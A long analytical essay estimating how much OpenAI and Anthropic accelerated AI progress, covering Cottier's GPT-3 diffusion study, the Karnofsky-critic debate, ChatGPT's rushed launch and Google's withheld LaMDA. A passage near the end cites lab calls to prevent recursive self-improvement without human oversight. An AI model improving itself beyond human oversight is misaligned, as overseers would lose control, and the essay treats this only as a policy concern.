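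Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that by May 2022 several organisations had made their own GPT-3s, and that DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scaling. Two years earlier, Gwern had thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, which was wrong for at least DeepMind and Google Brain, the two that mattered most. But nobody had repeated the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3. PaLM, the largest dense model of the period, had only about three times as many parameters as GPT-3.

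Gwern's explanation of why the rivals hadn't moved earlier has held up better. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the summary of Cottier's series, DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power, but hadn't grasped how useful a model like GPT-3 would be or how predictably language models improve with scale. In *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, a former DeepMind employee agrees that ability and resources weren't the obstacle, but puts more weight on the company's culture. DeepMind rewarded papers in leading journals and liked problems that could clearly be solved, such as beating the best Go players or predicting the shapes of proteins. GPT-3 didn't "solve" anything in that sense, and in 2019 nobody could be sure that spending the money would produce anything impressive.

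If other labs were missing an insight, OpenAI supplied it by publishing the GPT-3 paper. That would explain why DeepMind and Google showed so little interest before May 2020 and caught up so fast afterwards. It would also make the counterfactual hard to estimate, because the timing of an insight is harder to predict than the end of a chip shortage.

### How Cottier got to six months

Cottier studied how AI advances spread from one developer to another for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. He made case studies of nine models, including GPT-3 itself. Seven were GPT-3-like, and he chose the other two, which were clearly weaker, for other reasons. His database of these models combines information from published papers with his own estimates. To assess GPT-3's effect on DeepMind and Google, he relied on trends in training, evidence about GPT-3's publicity, and comments from Irving,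 former Google engineer Iulia Turc, and an unnamed researcher at an AI safety lab, all of whom had worked on large language models.

He first asked when people would have expected a model trained with as much computing power as GPT-3, given what they knew just before it appeared. He answered in three ways.

His first method extended the average trend in training computation. He used five trend lines from Epoch AI's data, which covered different periods and either language models or all AI systems. They put the expected date between 9 and 75 months after the actual one. The average is 25 months when the trend lines are weighted by how relevant he thought each was.

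However, an average trend is a poor guide to record-breaking models, because the biggest models are usually well above it. Meena, for example, used roughly ten times as much training computation as the trend predicted. Cottier therefore also calculated when the trend for language models would reach a tenth of GPT-3's computation, and got late July 2020, only two months after GPT-3's publication.

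The remaining figure came from the researcher at the safety lab, who thought GPT-3 had pushed other labs towards scaling "about a year earlier than they otherwise would have". Cottier counted this as 12 months. He gave 30% of the weight to the average trend, 50% to the upper range and 20% to the researcher, so the combined estimate was

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months.

His 90% interval for this was 5 to 17 months, which is probably too narrow. He gave each of the three figures a margin of ten months either way, which is the standard deviation of the trend-line results excluding the outlier of 75 months. One standard deviation normally covers only about two thirds of cases. He also combined the figures as if their errors were independent, although two of them used the same data, and he acknowledged that the interval should be wider for this reason. If all three were wrong in the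 same direction, the interval would run from 1 to 21 months. The estimate also depends on how the figures are weighted, since someone who trusted only the upper range would conclude that GPT-3 had arrived just two months early.

Cottier then used the 11 months as a starting point for estimating a different quantity, the speed-up at DeepMind and Google. He lowered it to six months because Turc had told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but that she didn't think it surprised researchers at the cutting edge, and because the trend lines didn't fully capture the leading developers' growing interest in language models since 2018, when OpenAI published the first GPT and Google published BERT. He widened the 90% interval to 1–18 months because he knew almost nothing about the two companies' plans in 2020.

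So only the 11 months came from a calculation, and the reduction to six was a reasonable judgement, though someone with the same evidence could have chosen four or nine. The testimony doesn't narrow the estimate much either. Irving, who was in the best position to know what happened at DeepMind, confirmed that GPT-3 had an effect but didn't put a number on it. Turc thought somebody else would "inevitably" have reached the same scale, but said she couldn't make an educated guess about when.

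Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI hadn't published the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers, it would have been six months before anyone else made the same discoveries, again with an interval of 1 to 18 months. He took this number from his estimate for DeepMind and Google, so it isn't independent support.

### Insider knowledge, the paper or the hype

Cottier couldn't tell whether DeepMind and Google sped up because of "insider knowledge", the publication of GPT-3, the hype that followed, or some combination. He guessed, with low confidence, that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 in October 2019. He had heard from people at leading labs that news of unpublished work sometimes leaks between them, so rivals may have known something about GPT-3 before the paper came out.

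The GPT-3 paper itself attracted little attention. Its writers deliberately made it dull, and OpenAI published it without the blog post that usually accompanied its big results. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak until 11 July, then peaked in the week of 19 July. By then OpenAI had given some developers access, and they were posting demonstrations on Twitter of the model writing working software. DeepMind didn't start training Gopher until November, late enough for the paper, the developer access or the demonstrations to have influenced it. Irving didn't make clear which of these he meant when he mentioned the push from GPT-3.

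If the demonstrations persuaded the rivals, OpenAI could have avoided most of the speed-up by waiting longer to give developers access to the model, but if insiders had already spread the news, even withholding the paper wouldn't have helped much. Cottier ranked publicity as the most important accelerating factor across all his cases, but he was very uncertain whether it changed what any particular leading developer did.

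OpenAI held the paper back, partly to slow progress towards AGI. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published it four months earlier. A senior OpenAI employee told another researcher, Toby Shevlane, that the delay was something OpenAI could do about AGI, but added that a matter of months "doesn't really count". The employee also recalled the strain of waiting when a competitor might publish first. If Cottier is right that the nearest competitor was probably at least several months away, OpenAI may have had less reason to hurry than it thought.

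### Why this is not yet a timeline shift

Cottier estimated how much sooner two companies did their work on large language models. That work could have come six months sooner with almost no change in when AGI arrives.

If OpenAI had trained GPT-3 and kept it completely secret, DeepMind and Google would have started later, but OpenAI could still have gone on to build larger models. If OpenAI was going to reach AGI first, its rivals' delay would have mattered only to the extent that it also slowed OpenAI down. It might have, because the leading developer can learn from what the others publish. With Chinchilla, for example, DeepMind found a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Rethink Priorities estimates that this cut the computing needed to match GPT-3 to about a third. Every developer could use that result, including OpenAI, and DeepMind might have found it later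 if GPT-3 had stayed secret. OpenAI might also have moved more slowly with less competition. But nobody has shown that these effects add up to anything like six months.

Cottier's estimate also leaves the rest of OpenAI in place, including GPT-2 and the scaling laws. The baseline includes some of OpenAI's influence, because the trend lines that Cottier extended include the language models OpenAI had published before GPT-3. Even the early work that led to Gopher began soon after Irving arrived at DeepMind from OpenAI. On the other hand, without OpenAI, the people who believed most strongly in scaling would have worked somewhere else. Ilya Sutskever had come to OpenAI from Google, and if he had stayed at Google, he might have persuaded it to build a very large language model.

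Cottier's figures also allow a rough estimate of OpenAI's lead, which is what the commenters of 2020 were talking about. If OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, DeepMind finished Gopher 14 months later. Without the six-month speed-up, DeepMind would have taken 20 months, or between 15 and 32 months using the ends of Cottier's interval. That is roughly one to three years, so "at best a handful of years" looks like a fair guess. The two estimates are compatible because Cottier was estimating how much time DeepMind and Google gained from knowing about GPT-3, while the commenter was estimating how far behind they would have been without OpenAI's approach.

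DeepMind and Google could also have made up some of a 20-month delay by using newer chips, as the companies do in the story about a world without the three labs. Rethink Priorities estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and that OPT-175B's, two years later, cost $1.7 million. Part of the difference came from software and methods that other developers had published in the meantime, but a good deal also came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient.

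## Anthropic: three to five months, or very little

OpenAI hurried DeepMind and Google by letting them see GPT-3. Anthropic may have hurried OpenAI by competing with it. A company that fears a close rival is about to launch something may release its own product early, and the rest of the field may then move sooner too. In mid-2023, a critic of Anthropic guessed that such pressure had shortened the time to AGI by three to five months over the previous nine months, in a comment on Holden Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023). Karnofsky thought the effect was smaller but didn't give a number.

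Karnofsky had personal reasons to want the answer to be small. He disclosed in the post that his wife was a co-founder and the president of Anthropic and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He had also co-founded Open Philanthropy, which had funded OpenAI, and he has since joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. His replies don't rely on inside information, so readers can judge the reasoning for themselves.

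### The critic's estimate

Karnofsky had argued in the post that a careful AI company could do a lot of good, for instance by paying for safety research and setting an example for other labs. He thought it could avoid speeding up AI much "simply by not releasing anything that's more advanced" than what other labs had released. The critic replied that a company near the front makes the leader "feel the heat" whatever its intentions. Karnofsky agreed that it would add some pressure, but he expected the effect to be small in a field with many competitors, because the leader would feel plenty of pressure without any one of them. He asked for numbers.

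The critic didn't think there were many competitors. In mid-2023 only OpenAI and Anthropic had released models of that quality, and Google hadn't been a serious competitor since ChatGPT came out. Without Anthropic, the critic argued, OpenAI could have rested for longer after ChatGPT, and again after GPT-4 instead of adding plugins or a tool for running code. Anthropic had just extended its chatbot, Claude, to take in about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, and the critic expected OpenAI to look for an impressive response.

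The critic guessed that Anthropic had caused two significant features and shortened timelines by three to five months, mostly because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out earlier than they otherwise would have. The critic was also generally suspicious of the argument that somebody else would have done the same thing anyway, because it requires too much certainty about the counterfactual and leaves out side effects, such as a new competitor showing investors that it is possible to compete with the leader.

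Gaining three to five months in nine would mean that the field made twelve to fourteen months of progress in that time, a third to a half faster than it would have without Anthropic. For most of those nine months, Anthropic had no public product. If the same rate had continued until the end of 2026, Anthropic would have taken another 14 to 23 months off the timeline. The critic didn't suggest that, and the guess makes more sense as a one-time gain from the two early releases.

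### Whether OpenAI was afraid of Anthropic

There is now good evidence that it was, at least for ChatGPT. In June 2026 Reuters published an account of the rivalry, which ran in BNN Bloomberg as *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) and in Inside Retail. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI heard in mid-November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that Altman immediately ordered staff to prepare a competing product as fast as possible. One person remembered the order as "we got to ship this in two weeks". ChatGPT came out on 30 November.

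Two weeks was enough because OpenAI already had most of what it needed. Some employees were building a "super-assistant" on its best models, and Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. According to the same four people, OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. If that would have happened without the rumour, Anthropic brought ChatGPT forward by 104 days, or 3.4 months. The critic's estimate of three to five months was a good guess about the product.

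The anonymous sources spoke in 2026, when both companies were preparing to go public, and may have had reasons to describe events as a contest between the two. But part of their account had been published by February 2023. In a New York Times article that month, reposted by the blogger Tony (2023), Kevin Roose wrote that OpenAI's staff got an unexpected order in mid-November 2022 to release a chatbot fast. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, summarised the article as saying that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by "other companies".

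Anthropic wasn't the only rival with a chatbot. Google had LaMDA, and if Anthropic hadn't existed, a rumour about Google might have had the same effect a few weeks later. But OpenAI's decision seems to have been close. Willison (2025) recalls a Forbes report that OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT at all, in which Brockman said that none of them had been "that enamored by it". If the decision was that close, the rumour about Anthropic could well have been decisive.

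We also have to decide where Anthropic's founders would have worked without it. Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and Reuters counts him among the people responsible for the technology behind ChatGPT. If he and his colleagues had stayed, OpenAI might have had a good chatbot sooner. They might also have persuaded OpenAI to keep it private for a while, as Anthropic did with Claude. The critic's estimate removes Anthropic without considering where its people would have worked instead.

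The evidence that Anthropic sped up GPT-4 is much weaker. According to Reuters, OpenAI had planned to release the assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, and GPT-4 did come out that month. If OpenAI already had March in mind before it heard the rumour, the rumour changed ChatGPT's release date but not GPT-4's. OpenAI did worry about racing when it prepared to release GPT-4. It wrote that racing could lower safety standards and accelerate AI timelines, and it considered announcing the model quietly, but decided against that because a quiet launch hadn't worked for ChatGPT. None of this shows that Anthropic made GPT-4 come out sooner, and the critic offered no separate evidence that it had.

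### Karnofsky's replies

Karnofsky first replied that it is "a big leap" from a product coming out N months earlier to transformative AI arriving N months earlier. (Transformative AI would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and can stand in for AGI here.) He thought other technological breakthroughs made this fairly clear, since releasing products at different times would have had little effect on them, but he gave no examples.

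The critic agreed that the two weren't the same, but thought the real shift was probably larger than N months, because an earlier release brings in money, researchers and demand for chips sooner, and better AI then helps people build the next AI. The critic added that ChatGPT, unlike a typical product release, had been a "massive game changer" for the whole field.

Karnofsky then explained why he expected less than N. He asked what would have happened if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back longer but still released GPT-4 on the same day. This leaves out the critic's claim that GPT-4 had also come early, but it fits what Reuters later reported. Karnofsky was relying on the New York Times, which seemed to him to imply that OpenAI had rushed out something it would otherwise have bundled with GPT-4.

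In that world, he argued, scaling and research would have continued. A lot of new money and people came in after ChatGPT, but he thought companies already working on AI mattered far more than newcomers. Those companies were rich enough to work at nearly full speed during the few months between ChatGPT and GPT-4.

This is convincing for OpenAI, which was spending those months on GPT-4 anyway, but less convincing for Google. The history of GPT-3 showed that a company can go years without trying to build something it has the money for. Reuters describes ChatGPT as "upending tech giants' previous product roadmaps", which suggests that Google had been working hard on other things. If ChatGPT had come out a few months later, Google might have followed its old plans for a few more months.

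His next point was about what makes people invest. He described two simple models:

- ChatGPT created as much excitement as the field could absorb, and from then on only time limited how fast money and talent could arrive. If ChatGPT had come out three months later, the boom would have been three months later as well.
- Investment depends on how impressive the best visible AI is. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive in March 2023 without ChatGPT before it, so investment would have caught up as soon as people saw it.

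He guessed that the truth was somewhere in between. He thought revenue depended on both time and ability, and image generators such as Midjourney were attracting investors independently.

We can't tell from the investment figures which model is closer to the truth. The boom began only in 2024, when investors had been looking at GPT-4 for about a year, as we'd expect if they were responding to AI's ability. But a company that panicked in December 2022 would also have needed time to find land, power and chips, so the first model could also explain the delay.

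Karnofsky also mentioned an effect in the opposite direction. If ChatGPT had come out later, politicians would have started paying attention to AI later too. He suspected that regulation depends more on elapsed time than research does, because governments respond to hype and then take a certain time to act. If regulation slows AI down, getting it earlier would offset some of the speed-up, though it's hard to say how much, and weak regulation would offset none of it.

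### Whether a head start compounds

Karnofsky didn't see why the shift would ever be more than N months. He thought the events the critic listed, such as impressive demonstrations and a rush of investment, were nearly certain to happen before AGI anyway, so if they all happened three months early, AGI would arrive three months early too.

Suppose you open a savings account in January instead of April, with the same deposit and interest rate. The difference in money keeps growing because the interest earns interest, but the earlier account always reaches any given balance exactly three months sooner. Similarly, when AI helps build better AI, a head start gives a growing lead in ability, but the lead in time stays the same.

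The critic's claim can still be right if Anthropic increased the field's rate of progress. Continued competition after ChatGPT, with each company hurrying to answer the other's latest feature, speeds up the field for as long as it lasts. The critic seems to have had this partly in mind, since the comment describes each new feature as putting pressure on the next team. But this differs from the argument that the effect of an early product compounds, and it needs evidence about the years after 2023. The early release of ChatGPT alone accounts for at most about three and a half months.

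Anthropic's effect was probably smaller than the critic's three months. Christiano put ChatGPT's own effect at one to four weeks, and Habryka put it at eight to sixteen. Both estimates compare what happened with something close to OpenAI holding ChatGPT back until GPT-4. If Anthropic was the only reason ChatGPT came out early, all of those weeks are also Anthropic's effect. If there is a two-thirds chance that OpenAI would otherwise have waited for GPT-4, and a one-third chance that it would have launched ChatGPT at about the same time anyway, Christiano's range becomes roughly one to three weeks and Habryka's five to eleven. Only the top of Habryka's original range, with all of it attributed to Anthropic, reaches three months. These weeks are part of OpenAI's effect too.

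Karnofsky's last point, which he considered more important, was that circumstances had changed. In mid-2022 he had been considerably more negative about the idea of a successful, careful AI lab, because he worried about "exactly the kind of acceleration effects" that the critic described. By 2023 ChatGPT was out and the boom had started, so he thought one more company could add much less acceleration. He said the downsides had kept falling since, but he remained ambivalent.

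That is a reason to worry less about what Anthropic would do after 2023, but it doesn't make the effect in 2022 any smaller. If anything, it implies that a new lab could have made a real difference just before ChatGPT, when Anthropic seems to have done so.

### What Anthropic said it was doing

Anthropic had tried to avoid this. In *Core views on AI safety* it wrote that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. It trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude in 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

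Some people understood this as a promise. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds work on AI risk, got the impression from Amodei that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern had a similar impression. Anthropic never made a firm public commitment of that kind, although the idea seems to have been part of how it presented itself around 2022.

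Toner, then on OpenAI's board, praised the decision in a paper she co-wrote in 2023. She contrasted ChatGPT's launch with Anthropic's choice to hold Claude back until another company had released something similar, which she thought showed a willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting". If Reuters is right, though, the corner-cutting began with a rumour about Anthropic's own chatbot, even though Claude hadn't been released. Karnofsky's rule of never releasing anything more advanced than other labs have released wouldn't have prevented this, because Anthropic was following it at the time.

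Whether holding Claude back helped depends on the comparison. If Anthropic had launched it in mid-2022 and it had caught on as ChatGPT did, the boom would have started perhaps half a year earlier. Anthropic therefore delayed things compared with a less cautious version of itself, but it probably still made ChatGPT come out sooner than if Anthropic had never existed. Its defenders tend to make the first comparison and its critics the second, so both can be right.

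Anthropic's recent statements are more openly about speed. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). A second essay followed, which, as outlined in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), includes a legal speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI systems that build better versions of themselves with nobody in control. He was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that labs adopt common limits on their models and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Common limits would weaken the pressure to release early,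 because a company wouldn't have to fear that its rival was about to pass it.

These statements are about what everyone should do from now on. They contain no estimate of how much Anthropic itself has sped things up.

### Anthropic at the front

When the critic and Karnofsky argued in 2023, Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, and Reuters estimates that catching up took about three years. In late 2025 Anthropic released a strong update to its coding tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI responded by moving more resources into its own, Codex. By November 2026 the two companies' best models were tied at 174 points in *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026), which called the frontier "a two-horse race".

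A later assessment on LessWrong concluded that Anthropic now shortens timelines "at least a little", though "not actually that much". Its author thought that few companies were at the frontier, so Anthropic still put some pressure on OpenAI to release things less carefully. Even a company with no interest in catastrophic risks has reasons to delay a product that might be buggy or insecure, but a close competitor makes it more willing to release the product anyway. The author thought that Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic had probably shortened timelines significantly, but that this no longer mattered much for deciding what the company should do next.

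Other sources also blame the split itself. Barrington Hills Observer (2023) published a history of the AI labs in which each falling-out among the founders created more competition and pushed the companies to advance AI faster. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, likewise attributes a "race-like dynamic" to the break between OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither gives a number for the speedup, which is harder to establish than the race itself because it depends on how fast one company would have gone alone.

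The labs are visibly racing. Tech Brew's *A heated rivalry* (2026) described a week in February 2026 that included competing product launches and attempts to poach each other's staff. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, a company that ranks AI models, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, "the bet will be that OpenAI is soon to follow and vice versa". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and within weeks it accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by the payments company Ramp, against 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. A week after Amodei called for a slowdown, three sources said that Anthropic was considering a new release to counter Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). One said that the company was still evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision.

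Competition over coding tools could matter more for AGI than competition over chatbots. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could hardly program four years earlier, but now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. If Claude Code made OpenAI improve Codex sooner, and both tools speed up AI research, then Anthropic is increasing the rate of progress as well as bringing some progress forward. Nobody has measured by how much, but if Anthropic's presence makes the whole field 1% faster for three years, AGI comes eleven days sooner, and if it makes the field 5% faster, AGI comes nearly two months sooner.

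Anthropic's own methods might also be hard to replace. In December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and many took far fewer (reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). That was less than people had generally assumed. Anthropic must know something useful to do so well with such modest training runs, and another company with the same chips might not have matched it. This knowledge speeds up other labs only if it leaks. The LessWrong author thought that little had leaked, at least about reasoning models, before OpenAI and the Chinese lab DeepSeek made the main ideas public.

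Reasoning models are also the strongest argument for keeping the estimate for 2024 low. Epoch AI found that scores on its index of AI capabilities began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived. Reuters reports that Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models around late 2024, after he saw OpenAI's early success with them. So Anthropic's presence probably explains little of the largest recent change in the pace of AI.

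It also matters who would be left if Anthropic disappeared. Karnofsky told Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that less cautious rivals would think "This is awesome!", because they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily hire people who want to work at the frontier. This is a good argument that Anthropic's researchers and customers would mostly go elsewhere. It's a weaker argument that rivals would stay under as much pressure, since a company that has just lost its closest competitor can take longer over its next release. But Google and the Chinese developers of open models would still be there, and together they put more pressure on OpenAI than anyone did in November 2022.

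Anthropic's move to the front is therefore a reason to raise the estimate for 2025 and 2026 above what Karnofsky expected in 2023, though we can't say by how much. Release dates have also become a poorer guide to research. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic had three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model was much more capable than the company's best public model, Fable 5.2. A lab can use such models in its own research for months before customers see them, so a race to release may change what the public gets without changing much inside the labs.

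Anthropic has since slowed some of that internal work by delaying pre-training of its next model, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, until at least January 2027 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). If fear of Anthropic makes OpenAI hurry, OpenAI should now feel able to slow down a little too. If OpenAI keeps the same pace, the delay will weaken Anthropic's position somewhat and hardly change when AGI arrives.

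## OpenAI: estimates of several years

Anthropic could hurry OpenAI into releasing a chatbot in November 2022 because OpenAI had already built most of one. Without OpenAI, someone else would have had to build a language model good enough to run a chatbot, and then the chatbot itself. Two writers have guessed how many years that would have taken.

In 2023 a commenter on LessWrong wrote that OpenAI had burned "3 to 7 years of the timeline". In a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Remmelt Ellen guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by "at least a few years". Even three years is about ten times Habryka's highest original estimate for ChatGPT, and seven is not far short of the decade that the investor Garry Tan has suggested. But the commenter and Ellen were both estimating how much sooner a chatbot arrived, rather than AGI, and neither showed a calculation.

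### Three to seven years

The commenter was answering Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who had defended OpenAI in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). Critch thought people were vilifying the company too much, since its products had helped the public discuss AI in concrete terms. The commenter agreed that OpenAI was better than most of the companies that might have taken its place, but thought the difference was too small to make up for the lost years.

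The commenter got the number by "eyeballing" how much later someone would have developed abilities like ChatGPT's if OpenAI hadn't made two bets, scaling up GPT-2 into GPT-3 and investing in RLHF. The commenter thought that few organisations were in a position to try either, and that even fewer would have done so in the near term. The commenter called the result "not a very confident number" and asked for better-informed estimates.

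The commenter chose ChatGPT as the milestone because that was when the world started paying attention to AI. Once anyone had built something like it, a model as impressive as GPT-4 would have followed within three years, because bigger language models would have been an obvious thing to try. Nearly all the delay would therefore have come before the first successful chatbot. Calling it a delay to "the timeline" assumes that AGI would have been delayed by about as long. The commenter found that plausible because they thought progress depended more on new insights than on cheaper computing power.

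Three to seven years after ChatGPT's release is November 2025 to November 2029, so a world without OpenAI might still have no equivalent of ChatGPT at the end of 2026. The delay is shorter in the fictional history, where the public discovers language models in the spring of 2025, even though that history removes DeepMind and Anthropic as well.

The two bets probably don't account for equal shares of the delay. If Christiano was right that training on good dialogue would have worked about as well for ChatGPT, little time would have been lost without RLHF, so most of the three to seven years must come from GPT-3.

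We can test that against the price of training. If the whole delay had fallen on GPT-3, the model would have appeared between May 2023 and May 2027. By Gwern's figures for GPT-3's cost and how fast such costs fall, training it would have cost about $1 million in May 2023 and $130,000 in May 2027. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, but a seven-year delay would still mean that nobody made a GPT-3 until the training run cost less than many companies pay one engineer for a year. Another LessWrong commenter, who used to do "somewhat fringe AI stuff" as a hobby, was almost certain that they would have noticed the opportunity as hardware got cheaper, and couldn't imagine being the only one.

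But people do miss cheap opportunities, as they did for years before AlexNet. A third commenter complained that people treat technology as predetermined, and pointed out that the world more or less abandoned solar power for a couple of decades when neither excitement nor market pressure supported it.

Language models were in a better position than solar power because neural networks already had a profitable use. Google co-founder Sergey Brin recalled in *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) that the company used neural networks for some of its search work even before its researchers invented the transformer. Google would have had reason to keep improving its language models whether or not anyone thought they led to AGI. The upper end of the range is therefore hard to believe, but a delay of three years is more plausible because it would require only the kind of hesitation OpenAI's rivals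 showed.

### Ellen's evidence

Ellen gives much more evidence of that hesitation. He wrote the essay to persuade people worried about AI risk to stop supporting Anthropic, whose founders he accuses of speeding up AI while claiming to put safety first. He says it is "not a balanced analysis" because Anthropic's staff had already made the case for their work and he thought readers needed a clear case against it. He also doubts that anyone can keep AGI under control for long.

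He gives his figure in a single sentence, with the words "I guess", and sets no upper limit. Most of the surrounding evidence comes from a book about OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao, which he quotes at length.

Hao describes how OpenAI paid for GPT-3. In early 2019 Microsoft's executives, except for Bill Gates, were ready to invest in the company. OpenAI's game-playing program and robotic hand hadn't impressed him. He wanted an AI that could read books, grasp scientific ideas and answer questions about them. In April a few researchers flew to Seattle and showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which could summarise documents a little and more or less answer questions. The demonstration won him over just enough for Microsoft to invest $1 billion.

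Microsoft then built OpenAI a supercomputer with ten thousand of Nvidia's best chips. Amodei wanted to use all of them at once to train GPT-3, when researchers considered a model large if it was trained on a few dozen. Many of his colleagues doubted that this would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually. But OpenAI's leaders supported him, for different reasons. Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scaling, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to take the biggest gamble possible.

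Ellen thinks the events that led to GPT-3 could easily have gone differently. If Amodei's team hadn't scaled up GPT-2 so fast, Microsoft might not have invested, and without that money OpenAI couldn't have afforded GPT-3. He thinks OpenAI might even have collapsed, since it was a non-profit paying some of the most sought-after researchers in the industry and kept trying things that made no money.

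Hao also describes how other companies reacted to GPT-3:

- At Google, Jeff Dean, then head of research, urged his division to combine the computing power of its separate projects and train one giant model. Google's leaders didn't do this until ChatGPT frightened them into declaring a "code red".
- At Meta (then Facebook), researchers asked for the resources to build large language models and their leaders refused. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, disliked OpenAI's approach and thought it would soon reach its limits.
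- In China, companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu added large models to their research but didn't put other projects aside for them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team there, however good, would have got $1 billion for a technology without a clear account of what it would be good for. Investors paid up only after ChatGPT had shown that people wanted it.

Hao set out to examine OpenAI's claim that somebody else would have done the same thing anyway. She came to doubt this even of Silicon Valley, where no other company put "unqualified sums" into scaling before ChatGPT. In her view, scaling this way required OpenAI's billionaire backers, its peculiar ideology and Altman's talent for raising money.

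### What the rivals were reluctant to do

Dean's later comments fit Hao's account. He said that merging Google Brain with DeepMind in 2023 let Google "pool the compute" for one large effort, Gemini (Fortune, 2024). Before that, Google had divided its chips among several projects. Even so, it published PaLM in April 2022, so the reluctance Hao describes didn't stop it from having a model of the kind ChatGPT needed.

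The same goes for the other companies on her list. Meta's researchers put together their own computing power after their leaders turned them down, and still produced OPT-175B. Baidu had built a model larger than GPT-3 the year before. None of these companies had to risk its survival to do this. Rethink Priorities estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about 1% of what Microsoft invested in OpenAI. A large company could spend that much on a research project without an articulated vision of where it would lead.

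Hao's evidence is therefore strongest in showing that before ChatGPT only OpenAI and its backers were prepared to spend billions on scaling. That matters a great deal for how soon the boom began and how soon anyone trained the much larger models that followed, but less for how soon a ChatGPT-like product appeared, which is what Ellen's estimate refers to.

Ellen's own argument about data is weaker than Hao's about money. Ellen writes that training on a library-sized collection of text was unheard of before OpenAI did it. But Google trained Meena, which came out before GPT-3, on 40 billion words of social media conversation, as much text as 400,000 books of 100,000 words each. OpenAI went further, but Google was already working on a similar scale.

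It's also unclear which counterfactual Ellen has in mind. His estimate is for the existence of OpenAI, but his essay is mostly about Amodei and the safety-minded researchers around him, and it asks what would have happened if they had refused to go on after the first GPT. OpenAI would still have had Sutskever, who officially directed the scaling of its language models, and Alec Radford, who built the first GPT. Ellen admits that his essay wrongly implies that Amodei's group did the work alone. Without that group, OpenAI might have reached ChatGPT a year or two late, or perhaps not at all, whereas if OpenAI hadn't existed, the same researchers would have been working elsewhere.

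One reader who disagreed with much of the essay still accepted that releasing GPT-3 "clearly accelerated timelines" and that Anthropic's leaders had advanced them significantly, but didn't say by how much. Both sides therefore agree that there was a speed-up, and the argument about its size depends largely on Google, the company best placed to have gone first.

### Google's unreleased chatbot

Another commenter under Critch's post agreed that OpenAI had probably sped things up overall, but thought that "Google-et-al were probably only ~6 months away" from releases of their own. Six months is a sixth of the low end of the three-to-seven-year range, and the commenter doesn't explain where the figure comes from.

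We know a fair amount about Google's position, mainly from a March 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation, which Fox Business republished as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Business Insider gives the same account of how the work began.

| Date | State of Google's chatbot |
|---|---|
| About 2018 | Daniel De Freitas, an engineer, starts it as a side project |
| 2020 | Google publishes a paper on it, under the name Meena, but refuses its makers even a limited release |
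| 2020–2021 | Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, joins the project. The team adds data and computing power and renames the chatbot LaMDA. Google tests it in its voice assistant but won't allow a public demonstration |
| May 2021 | Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presents two recorded conversations with LaMDA |
| November 2021 | De Freitas and Shazeer, frustrated, have left Google and set up Character Technologies |
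| May 2022 | Google considers releasing a version of LaMDA at its annual conference and decides against it |

Google thus had a chatbot good enough to publish a paper about almost three years before ChatGPT, but it kept refusing to let the public use it. According to Fox Business, executives feared for the company's reputation and for the search advertising that brought in most of its revenue. Their concern was reasonable, since in 2016 users had goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into supporting Hitler, and Google had been through public rows about its own AI research. A start-up without a search business had much less to lose.

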